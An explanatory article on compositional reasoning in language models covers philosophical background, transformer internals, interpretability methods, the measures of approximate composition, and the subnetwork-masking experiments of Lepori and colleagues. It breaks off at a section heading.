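# Approximate Compositional Reasoning in Language Models: Evidence That Networks Separate and Recombine Features

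## What is compositional reasoning, and what else could a network be doing?

Compositional reasoning means handling something complex by working with its parts and how they fit together. For example, someone who has never seen the sentence "the dentist photographed a purple canoe" understands it at once because the words and grammar are familiar. Philosophers and linguists have long considered this ability central to human thought. Many of them doubted that artificial neural networks, which learn from examples and start with no rules of grammar or logic, could have it. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce and interpret new sentences fluently, but that doesn't show how they do it. Some researchers think the networks separate a problem or a meaning into parts and recombine them, imperfectly and without built-in symbols, but a network might also get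 the same results in other ways.

The property at issue is *compositionality*: the parts of a whole, and the way they combine, determine the whole. For language, the usual statement, which serves as the reference point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. The main reason to believe this comes from what speakers can do. Speakers show *productivity*: from a finite stock of words and rules they produce and understand a practically unlimited number of new sentences. They also show *systematicity*, meaning that their abilities come in related groups. In the example that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Compositionality would explain why.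 A person who knows the two names, the verb and the rule for putting subject before verb before object needs nothing further for the second sentence. (The pair also shows why the definition mentions the way parts combine, since the two sentences contain the same words and mean different things.)

This is an inference to the best explanation, and it has weaknesses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pressed the argument hardest, but even their *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) required only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. It also granted that idioms are exceptions, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch". So human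 compositionality, the standard people use to judge networks, is itself somewhat inconsistent.

### Three ways to handle a blue circle

A system that responds correctly to blue circles might do so by applying explicit rules to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The rule depends only on the form of the expression, so it works for any P and Q, however long. Such a machine would store something like "blue & circle", with the symbol for blue literally part of that expression. The rule that extracts "it is blue" from this expression also extracts "it is brown" from "brown & cow". A system that can represent a blue circle and a red square in this way has everything it needs to represent a blue square.

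Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex representation to literally contain its parts. They compared the tape machine with a simple network in which one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The network makes the same inference, but its "A and B" node has no part that stands for "A", even though the label a human wrote for it on the diagram does.

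*Template matching* compares the whole input with stored examples, without breaking it into parts, and gives the response that goes with the closest one. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this to learning a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book. Someone who did this could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A template matcher that has stored blue circles and green squares doesn't represent colour separately from shape, so it can only respond to a green circle as it would to the closest stored example. When many stored examples are similar to the input, the closest one will often give the right answer, so template matching is hard to rule out for models trained on trillions of words. Millière and Buckner point out that these models produce text absent from their training data, so they are not literal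 phrase books. They describe a more serious sceptical position, that the models interpolate between memorized examples and fail where examples run out.

A network could also learn separable parts. Without a programmer supplying a symbol for blue or a rule for joining it to a shape, training would give the network one internal pattern for the colour and another for the shape, and either could change without the other. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) starts from a definition of this kind, in which a system represents *blue circle* compositionally if it can entertain *blue* independently of *circle*, and the reverse. The paper then searches trained networks for separate sets of weights that carry out separate subtasks. Unlike symbols on a tape, learned parts can overlap or affect one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks must either lack systematicity or merely implement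 a symbol system, which began a dispute over whether such parts are an alternative to symbols or a form of them.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

Nearly all the evidence about language models concerns one design, the transformer. Like other neural networks, it consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes the result on. The *weights* are the numbers that multiply those inputs. Training a language model adjusts its weights a little at a time to improve its prediction of the next word. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes for one input. The network uses the same weights to process "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", but it computes different activations for each.

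Processing starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At first this vector is generic: "bank" gets the same one whether the sentence concerns rivers or money. The layers then refine it. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (usually called an MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the result is what *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on monitoring models while they run, describes as a running sum to which every block writes. Researchers call this sum the *residual stream*. In the simplest notation, if $x_{l-1}$ is a token's vector on entering layer $l$, then

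$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the attention block and $m_l$ that of the MLP. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields a probability for every possible next token.

Attention is the step that lets one word affect the treatment of another. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain it through three vectors that the network computes at every position. The query corresponds to the information a position needs, the key to the information a position has on offer, and the value to the content that will travel if query and key match. The network scores each match by a dot product, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions:

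$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. In "The keys to the cabinet", the network has to predict a plural verb right after a singular noun. A query at "cabinet" that matches the key at "keys" would bring the plural across. No designer specifies that any query should do this. Training settles what queries, keys and values carry.

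Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a token's vector is always a sum of contributions. The vector may also be a sum of meaningful parts, such as one for "plural" and one for "noun", but the design doesn't guarantee this. The terms that the layers add need not correspond to any property a person would name.

### Features, probes, ablations and activation edits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by studying models' internal mechanisms, and four of its terms recur throughout the evidence on composition.

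A *feature* is a property of the input that the network's internal state encodes, such as "plural" or "written in Python". Some features are easy to spot. Barez and colleagues write that researchers who inspected earlier networks neuron by neuron found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Other features are spread over many neurons and are harder to find.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read a feature from a network's activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, names the residual stream as the most common target for probes. To probe for grammatical number, researchers record the activations at some layer for sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the activations contain information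 about number, but not that the network uses it.

*Ablation* means removing part of a network, or setting it to zero, to see which behaviour gets worse. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that the model relied on that information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, notes that ablation suggests a part was necessary only on the inputs tested, and that another part might compensate on different ones.

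An *activation edit* adds a vector to the activations in order to change one feature and leave the others alone. If adding a "plural" vector while the model processes "The key" makes it continue with "are" instead of "is", without otherwise changing its behaviour, then the vector was enough to change the grammatical number in that context. In activation patching, a related method, researchers replace some of the activations for one input with those the network computed for another.

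Reading a feature's activation and intervening on the feature can lead to quite different conclusions about what it does. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses earlier measurements in which how strongly a feature activated was a poor predictor of how much the output changed when researchers switched it off.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

In an example retold by Russin and colleagues, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining a name to a predicate. Another has memorized each of the hundred sentences separately. The two speakers behave identically on those sentences, but Evans saw two ways to tell them apart. One could examine their internal states, or introduce a new name in a single sentence and see whether the speaker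 then understands that name with the other nine predicates.

Machine learning researchers have mostly relied on behavioural tests of *compositional generalization*, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. It is hard to be sure that a combination is new to a large language model, because the model was trained on so much text. Researchers therefore build artificial datasets in which, for instance, a word appears only as a subject during training and only as an object in the test. Success on such a test is good evidence that the network isn't just recalling memorized phrases, but it is weaker evidence about which parts the network has, and failure is even more ambiguous.

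Lepori and colleagues give the example of a system that is designed to represent shape and colour separately but still calls a blue circle red. The cause is its prior, the probability it gives each colour before any evidence arrives. To use invented numbers, suppose that 95 percent of the objects it has encountered were red and 5 percent were blue, and that its noisy colour sensor reads "blue" for 80 percent of blue objects and 20 percent of red ones. When the sensor reads "blue" for a blue circle, the weight for blue is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the weight for red is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the system answers "red circle" with about 83 percent confidence. It has failed a test of compositional generalization even though it represents shape and colour separately. A template matcher with many stored red circles could make the same mistake.

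Perfect success can be equally uninformative about how a network works. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. They found something close to a modular design in the Picbreeder network. In the trained network, single concepts were split into disconnected pieces, and aspects of the picture that should vary independently were tied together. Both networks produce the same colour at every pixel, so comparing their outputs could not have revealed this difference. These are toy networks that each draw one image, and the suggestion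 that large models have the same problem is a hypothesis. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that networks with the same outputs can have different internal structures.

Language models provide a less extreme case. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to report the order of a few objects after each of a hundred successive reshufflings. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring reshufflings into longer and longer stretches, layer by layer. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar layered procedure to choose among the remaining orders. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Models of both types could be accurate at lengths close to those in training, but those using the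 first method were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

That divergence is the practical reason to care about mechanism. The possible combinations of words, facts and instructions far outnumber any set of tests, so developers have to predict what a model will do on combinations that nobody has tried. If a model matches templates, developers need to know how closely a new input resembles its training data. If it recombines parts, it may be reliable even on inputs very unlike that data, provided that each part is familiar and the method of combining them still works. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five tasks, including judging whether an item's price lay between two bounds. They located the internal variables that caused right answers on ordinary inputs, then altered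 the inputs in ways that lowered accuracy, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Checking whether the model still computed those variables predicted which answers would be right better than earlier methods did, including the model's own confidence. The average gain was 13.84 percent on AUC-ROC, a measure of how reliably a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The method works only where the relevant variables are already known, and researchers have not identified them for most of what language models do.

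## What does it mean to compose only approximately?

Composition has an exact form that a network can satisfy or miss. Suppose a network represents an input $x$ by a vector $f(x)$, and that $x$ divides into the parts $x_a$ and $x_b$. The representation is compositional if

$$f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)$$

where $*$ is one rule for combining vectors, the same for every input. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, takes this condition from formal semantics and names two obstacles to using it on neural networks. A trained network has no dictionary that lists the vector for each part, and its representations may follow a pattern without satisfying the equation exactly. The remedy for both is to choose a rule, find the part vectors that make the rule work as well as possible, and measure how far it still misses.

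### The additive decomposition

The simplest useful rule is addition. For objects with a colour $a$ and a shape $b$, the additive decomposition is

$$Z(a,b) = Z_0 + A(a) + B(b) + \varepsilon(a,b)$$

Here $Z(a,b)$ is the network's internal state for the object, such as the residual stream at one layer. $Z_0$ is what all the objects' states have in common, $A(a)$ is the colour's contribution, $B(b)$ is the shape's, and $\varepsilon(a,b)$ is the error. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) applies the same form to models that write code, with one vector for what a program computes, one for its language and one for its implementation strategy.

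If the error could be any size, the formula would fit any set of vectors. Composing approximately therefore means that the error stays small when the same vector $A(\text{blue})$ is used for both circles and squares. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty part vectors plus $Z_0$ must approximate the vectors for a hundred objects.

The formula leads to a test that doesn't require knowing the parts. Subtract the state for a red circle from the state for a blue circle. $Z_0$ and $B(\text{circle})$ occur in both, so they cancel, and only the difference between the colours remains. The same happens with squares. In general, if the error is zero,

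$$Z(a_1,b_1) - Z(a_2,b_1) = A(a_1) - A(a_2) = Z(a_1,b_2) - Z(a_2,b_2)$$

and the four states are the corners of a parallelogram.

Imagine a network with two-dimensional states, where $Z_0 = (6,4)$. Blue contributes (2, 0) and red (−2, 0), while a circle contributes (0, 2) and a square (0, −2). Changing red to blue then adds (4, 0) to the state for either shape, so the four states form a perfect parallelogram. Now suppose the state for a blue square is (10, 4) instead of (8, 2). Changing red to blue still adds (4, 0) for circles but adds (6, 2) for squares.

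| Object | State without error | State with error | Best additive fit | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (8, 6) | (8, 6) | (8.5, 6.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Red circle | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (3.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Blue square | (8, 2) | (10, 4) | (9.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Red square | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (4.5, 2.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The gap between the two differences is (2, 2), which has a length of about 2.83. Since distances depend on the scale of a network's activations, researchers often compare directions instead, using the cosine of the angle between the differences. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and here it is 0.95. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses an average of such cosines as a "parallelism score". The cosine doesn't depend on length, though, so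 differences of (4, 0) and (40, 0) would score 1.

Another method is to fit all the states at once. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, estimate the vector for a feature by averaging all the states that share it, after subtracting the overall average. In the table, the blue objects average (9, 5) and all four objects average (6.5, 4.5), so blue's vector is (2.5, 0.5). Adding up the estimated parts gives the fourth column. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation among states that the sums explain:

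$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average}} = 1 - \frac{2}{38} \approx 0.95$$

Real networks do much worse than this invented one. Uselis and colleagues found values between 0.4 and 0.6 for a range of image networks, even after discarding directions unrelated to the labelled features. A random baseline gave values between 0.12 and 0.42.

The table also shows why a fit that has already used a combination will tend to understate how badly the parts predict it. Only the blue square is out of place, but the fit spreads the error evenly over all four objects, so each ends up about 0.71 away from its prediction. Predicting the blue square from the other three objects gives (8, 2), which is wrong by 2.83, four times as much.

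### The parallelogram test on words

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces the parallelogram to a 1973 paper by the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson. To complete "rat is to pig as goat is to...", their model starts at "goat" and takes the step that leads from "rat" to "pig". The idea became famous when researchers found that, in word vectors learned from text, king − man + woman was close to queen.

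This was weaker evidence than it seemed. The computed point often lies closest to one of the three input words, and the usual procedure returns the expected answer only because it excludes those words. "Queen" is also close to "king", so a rule that picks a word near "king" and ignores the other two input words can do well. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the standard test as a measure, though it accepts other evidence that word vectors contain consistent directions beyond plain similarity.

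Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the test inside the language model Llama-2-7b, with sums such as Athens − Greece + China, whose result should be nearest to Beijing. Accuracy was 47 percent on the raw states and 80 percent when they first passed the states through the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. They attribute the lower score to other information in a word's state, such as its spelling and first letter, which interferes with the arithmetic. Raw states may therefore score poorly even when the word meanings form a good parallelogram.

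Some relations, such as "opposite", can't be represented as a single step that is the same for every pair. The step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back, which is true only if the step has length zero. A network could therefore match every word with its opposite and still fail a test for a single step.

A good fit in vectors from outside a model is also little evidence that the model found its answers by adding vectors. Liu and colleagues gave 846 analogy problems to six large language models and collected human ratings for many of the answers. People preferred answers that formed better parallelograms in GloVe, a separate set of word vectors based on which words occur together. Parallelograms in the residual streams of four of the models predicted the ratings much less well, with standardized coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe.

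### Tree reconstruction error

Many inputs have more structure than a colour and a shape. "A red circle and a blue triangle" has parts within parts, and the right rule for combining them may not be addition. Andreas proposed a more general measure, *tree reconstruction error*. The researcher supplies a tree that shows how each input divides into parts, a distance $\delta$ between states, and a rule $*$. Each elementary part gets an adjustable vector. Applying the rule up the tree $d_i$ of input $x_i$ produces a prediction $\hat f_\eta(d_i)$, where $\eta$ stands for all the adjustable vectors, and an optimizer looks for the vectors that bring the predictions closest to the network's states:

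$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f_\eta(d_i)\big)$$

Each input's error is the distance that remains, and the network's score is the average error over all inputs. When the rule is addition and $\delta$ is squared distance, this gives the fit in the table, because $Z_0$ can be included in the colour vectors.

The error is zero for every input only if composition is exact under the chosen rule. The researcher has to restrict the rule beforehand, because an unrestricted rule could list the correct output for each pair of parts, and any network would then score perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates the same problem with an imaginary language in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks and "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances. A list of these meanings is a function from parts to wholes, but hardly anyone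 would call the language compositional. So a claim that a network is approximately compositional is incomplete unless it specifies the rule.

A low error can also be trivial. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about objects. Many of the low-error languages came from useless strategies, such as sending the same message for every object, which is easy to rebuild from parts. The score should therefore be paired with a check that the states still distinguish the inputs.

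The measure gave sensible results when applied to vectors for two-word phrases, with addition as the rule for combining words. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. The errors had a correlation of −0.34 with human ratings of how compositional the phrases are, which is modest but in the right direction. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the method to phrases in language models, taking the vectors for a phrase's two halves from the model itself instead of searching for them.

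### Why a score needs a baseline

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested additive composition on inputs left out of the fit. One experiment used 2,458 sentences from a dataset of dialogues, which were labelled with the kinds of information they contain. A request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark, for example, has labels for location, theatre name and genre. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same labels, which gave one vector for each of 90 label combinations. For each combination, they fitted one vector per label to the other 89 averages, added the vectors for the missing combination's labels, and compared the sum with that combination's actual average. They repeated the procedure 100 times with the labels shuffled.

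For SBERT, a network that produces sentence vectors, the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.78 with the real labels and 0.49 with shuffled ones. For Llama-2-7b, the figures were 0.94 and 0.82. Llama's raw score is higher, but its gain over shuffled labels is less than half of SBERT's. An untrained version of the language model BERT scored 0.99 with either set of labels, because its vectors for different sentences barely differed and so any prediction scored high.

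Guo and colleagues also checked whether the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction. For SBERT it was 59 percent of the time, against 4 percent with shuffled labels. The figure was 44 percent for the untrained BERT and only 48 percent after two million training steps. The untrained network probably scored this high because requests of the same kind share words, and even random weights turn shared words into similar vectors. Beating shuffled labels shows that the labels match something in the vectors, but that may be little more than vocabulary. Comparing against an untrained network helps show how much training has added.

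### Four ways to fall short

One overall score can't show why a network falls short of exact composition, and the possible reasons call for different tests.

The directions that represent different features may overlap. Suppose that changing red to blue adds (4, 0), and changing a square to a circle adds (4, 4). The states can still form a perfect parallelogram, but a probe that reads shape along the direction (4, 4) will register the change from red to blue as half a change of shape. Researchers detect overlap by measuring the angle between the directions, or by editing one feature and checking whether another changes. In the image networks that Uselis and colleagues studied, the average cosine between directions for different features was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Overlap doesn't necessarily destroy information. In the example, a probe that used only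 the second number would read the shape correctly for either colour.

Noisy parts leave errors that vary from input to input without a pattern. Reconstruction error picks this up, but it also picks up systematic misfits. Averaging over many inputs with the same features separates the two, because noise shrinks and a misfit that belongs to the combination stays. (The averaging in Guo and colleagues' experiment has this effect, so single sentences would probably fit less well than their scores suggest.)

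A network may also combine parts properly only in some cases. Christensen and colleagues allow for this when they note that compatibility constraints may restrict which combinations can occur. A network that fails badly on five combinations out of a hundred may have the same average error as one that is slightly off on all of them, so an average can hide the problem. To detect it, researchers need to measure the error for each combination separately, using parts estimated without that combination. The equivalent for behaviour is to test the network on combinations that were absent from its training data.

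A network may also contain the parts but use them only sometimes. Probes and reconstruction scores can't detect this because they only describe the network's states. Ablations and activation edits can, but researchers have to try them on many prompts, since the network may use a part with one wording and not with another. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, report a gap of this kind between what probes could read and how models answered. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the state is a sum of parts. *Beyond Decodability* reports that image networks trained from scratch often had features that a linear probe could read but lacked the additive structure needed to handle new combinations.

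### Red cars, small elephants, alleged thieves and turncoats

Adjective-noun phrases test the definition because some of them seem to be failures of composition but aren't. "Red car" is the easy case. A red car is red and is a car, and because cars are vehicles, it is also a red vehicle. Each word seems to make a fixed contribution, so addition is a reasonable model.

A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but it isn't a small animal. "Small" therefore can't stand for a fixed range of sizes. "Small elephant" is still compositional if "small" means something like "smaller than usual for its kind", with the noun supplying the kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with "cut". Cutting grass and cutting a cake are different activities, but the phrases are still compositional if the difference comes from the word "cut", whose meaning on a given occasion can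 depend on the words around it.

Even "small" could be additive. Suppose a small animal weighs half as much as usual, so a small elephant weighs 2,500 kilograms instead of 5,000 and a small mouse 10 grams instead of 20 (these numbers are invented). If a network encoded weight in kilograms, the two differences would be unequal and the parallelogram test would fail. If it encoded the logarithm of weight, halving would subtract the same amount for both animals and the test would succeed. So a network might fail the test only because it uses a different scale.

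Adjectives usually pick out a subset of the things the noun describes, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. The meaning still comes entirely from the parts. The phrase means that somebody has alleged that this person is a thief, and "alleged spy" works the same way. A network's state for "alleged thief" could still be a sum in which "alleged" makes its usual contribution, and later layers could use that contribution to avoid concluding that the person stole something.

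"Turncoat" is a real exception, since a turncoat isn't a coat and nobody could work out the meaning from "turn" and "coat". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that idioms barely weaken the case for compositionality, because that case rests on phrases people understand without having learned them individually. Tree reconstruction error would probably be high for "turncoat" if the researcher's tree split the word in two, and would disappear if the tree treated it as one unit. It is correct for a network to store the word whole, because treating turncoats as coats would apply composition too widely.

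However, we can't attribute every misfit to context. If "small" could contribute any vector depending on the noun, the decomposition would be as uninformative as one with unlimited error. Guo and colleagues raise this worry about transformers, which place no real limit on how far context can shift a word's meaning. Approximate composition requires the shift to follow a rule that extends to new nouns, as "smaller than usual for its kind" does. *Adjectives in context* defends compositionality in a similar way, with a single analysis meant to cover a large class of adjectives. Compounds are harder to explain this way. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, "dog spoon" can mean a spoon with a picture of a dog or a spoon that dogs have slobbered on, yet neither word seems to change its meaning.

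### Composition or overall similarity?

A network might handle "small hippo" correctly only because the phrase resembles "small elephant". This is template matching, and it can look a lot like approximate composition. The two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose a network has states for the blue circle (8, 6), the red circle (4, 6) and the red square (4, 2), and has to form one for a blue square it has not encountered. Composition applies the change from circle to square to the blue circle's state and gives (8, 2). A method based on overall similarity averages the states of the closest known objects, the blue circle and the red square, and gives (6, 4). This point is equally far from all four objects, so it indicates neither a colour nor a shape.

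If many similar examples were stored, the two methods would give nearly the same answer. Showing that similar inputs have similar states doesn't distinguish the methods either, because composition also predicts this. Andreas proves that, for suitable distances, a small reconstruction error limits how far apart the states can be for inputs with similar trees.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested the similarity account on questions like "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?". They had human ratings for 798 phrases, 180 of which never occur in a large body of web text. They wrote a program that stored the ratings for the most common quarter of the phrases and predicted the rest by analogy, for instance using "counterfeit watch" to predict the ratings for "counterfeit scarf". They measured the divergence between the predicted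 and actual spread of ratings, which is zero for a perfect match. On the 180 unseen phrases, the best version of the program scored 0.25, while the language model Llama 3 70B scored 0.17. The program did especially badly on "homemade money", because homemade things nearly always are what the noun names. Its errors also explained only 12 percent of the variation in Llama's, so the two didn't tend to fail on the same phrases.

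This is moderate evidence that Llama does more than compare phrases. The program had only 279 phrases to draw on, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully tell whether analogy itself is flawed or the program had too few good phrases to compare. They partly addressed this by asking people to answer using analogies of their own choosing, which could come from a lifetime of examples. For several phrases, these people's ratings still differed from those of people who had reasoned however they liked. That strengthens the case for composition in humans, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a language model matches templates using a far larger memory than the program's.

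## Did Lepori and colleagues find separate parts for separate subtasks?

Lepori and colleagues often found separate parts for separate subtasks, but not always. They trained small networks on rules with two parts, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it", and searched each network for a set of weights that handled one part of the rule and not the other. In many cases they found one, and removing it hurt the network's performance on that part much more than on the other. They call this property *structural compositionality*, meaning that the network carries out separate subroutines in separable subnetworks.

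Lepori and colleagues trained masks over a network's weights, whereas probing studies train classifiers on its activations. A mask keeps some of the network's weights and deletes the others, so a masked network can work only with weights that were already there. A probe has weights of its own, which affects what a positive result means. People often group the paper by Lepori and colleagues with probing work, and Russin and colleagues list it among studies that measure compositional structure in a model's internal representations.

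### A rule made of two simpler rules

Each rule has the form

$$C = SR_1 \wedge SR_2$$

where $SR_1$ and $SR_2$ are the subroutines, each a question with a yes-or-no answer, and $\wedge$ means "and". In the Inside-Contact task, every picture contains two shapes. $SR_1$ asks whether one shape is inside the other, and $SR_2$ asks whether they touch. A small circle pressed against the inner edge of a large square satisfies the whole rule. A circle floating in the middle of the square satisfies only $SR_1$, and a circle leaning against the square from outside satisfies only $SR_2$.

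The network learns the rule through an odd-one-out puzzle. It receives four pictures and has to pick the one that breaks the rule. Guessing gives the right answer 25 percent of the time. Other puzzles test one subroutine alone. In an inside puzzle, for example, the odd picture differs from the others in whether one shape is inside the other.

A network could solve the main puzzle by template matching. It might store a single template of one shape inside another and touching its edge, and choose the picture that least resembles that template. Its weights would then detect the combination as a whole, and no subset of them would detect "inside" separately from "touching".

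To look for such subsets, write the trained network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all its weights. A mask $m_1$ has one entry for each weight, either 1 (keep) or 0 (delete). It divides the network in two:

$$\text{subnetwork: } f(x;\, m_1 \odot \theta) \qquad \text{ablated remainder: } f(x;\, (1-m_1)\odot\theta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The mask assigns each weight to either the subnetwork or the remainder. If a network had the four weights (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, 2.0) and the mask were (1, 0, 0, 1), the subnetwork would have the weights (0.7, 0, 0, 2.0) and the remainder would have (0, −1.2, 0.4, 0).

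### How the search finds a small mask

A network with 20 weights has over a million possible masks, and these networks have millions of weights, so trying every mask is impossible. Lepori and colleagues used *continuous sparsification*, a method that Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, developed for shrinking networks. For the inside subroutine, the aim is to minimize

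$$L_{\text{inside}}\big(f(\cdot\,;\, m\odot\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_0$$

The first term measures how badly the masked network does on inside puzzles. The second, the L0 penalty, is the number of ones in the mask multiplied by a small number $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a mask that kept the whole network might do well on inside puzzles, leaving no remainder to test. With the penalty, each weight kept adds $\lambda$ to the total, so the mask should keep a weight only if doing so lowers the first term by more than $\lambda$.

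Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through many tiny changes, but a mask entry can't change a little, because it is either 0 or 1. The solution is to give each weight an adjustable number $s$ and temporarily replace the mask entry with

$$\sigma(\beta s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The number $\beta$, called the temperature, starts at 1 and rises during the search. The table shows its effect on two weights whose $s$ is just above and just below zero.

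| $s$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

At first the mask roughly halves both weights, and a small change in $s$ has a small, smooth effect on performance. Gradient descent can therefore raise $s$ for weights that help with inside puzzles, while the penalty lowers $s$ for every weight. As $\beta$ rises, the mask entries move towards 0 or 1, and at the end each weight with a positive $s$ gets a 1 and each weight with a negative $s$ gets a 0. Savarese and colleagues raised $\beta$ exponentially and found that a final value of 500 was enough, so halfway through the search $\beta$ is about 22.

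In the original method, Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and the mask together because they wanted a smaller network that worked well. Lepori and colleagues wanted to know what an already trained network contained, so they froze the weights and trained only the mask. The final rounding also matters because a mask with entries such as 0.3 would rescale weights, which might build a detector that the trained network did not contain.

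Earlier studies mostly drew a new random mask at each step of the search. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for subnetworks this way in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, and their results seem to conflict with those of Lepori and colleagues. Savarese and colleagues argue that random masks make training noisier and can make the network perform differently during the search than afterwards. In their pruning experiments, the version without randomness produced smaller networks that performed better.

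### Two predictions

If a network handles "inside" and "touching" separately, the subnetwork for "inside" should do well on inside puzzles and badly on contact puzzles. The remainder should do the opposite. For both, the score is accuracy on the target subroutine minus accuracy on the other one, so structural compositionality predicts a positive difference for the subnetwork and a negative difference after ablation. A network that knows only the combination should give differences close to zero. These accuracies are invented:

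| Network | Part tested | Inside puzzles | Contact puzzles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Inside subnetwork | 95% | 30% | +65 |
| Separate parts | Remainder | 35% | 90% | −55 |
| Combination only | "Inside" subnetwork | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Combination only | Remainder | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The second prediction is needed because a search that can delete any weight might create an inside detector from a network that doesn't use one. The search for the inside subnetwork does nothing to preserve the remainder's performance on contact puzzles, so if the remainder still does well on them, this is good evidence that the network had a separate way of detecting contact.

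The ablation test can also miss separate parts. Suppose a network had two copies of its inside detector and the small mask picked out only one. Removing that copy would leave the other, so performance on inside puzzles would hardly change and the difference would be near zero. A failed ablation test therefore doesn't show that a network matches templates.

Accuracy can also fall below chance, because a damaged network may consistently choose a wrong picture. Lepori and colleagues therefore counted any accuracy below 25 percent as 25 percent, the chance level. If a remainder got 5 percent on inside puzzles and 27 percent on contact puzzles, the raw difference of −22 points would wrongly appear to support the second prediction. The adjusted difference is −2 points, which correctly suggests that the remainder has kept neither ability.

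### What they found in images and sentences

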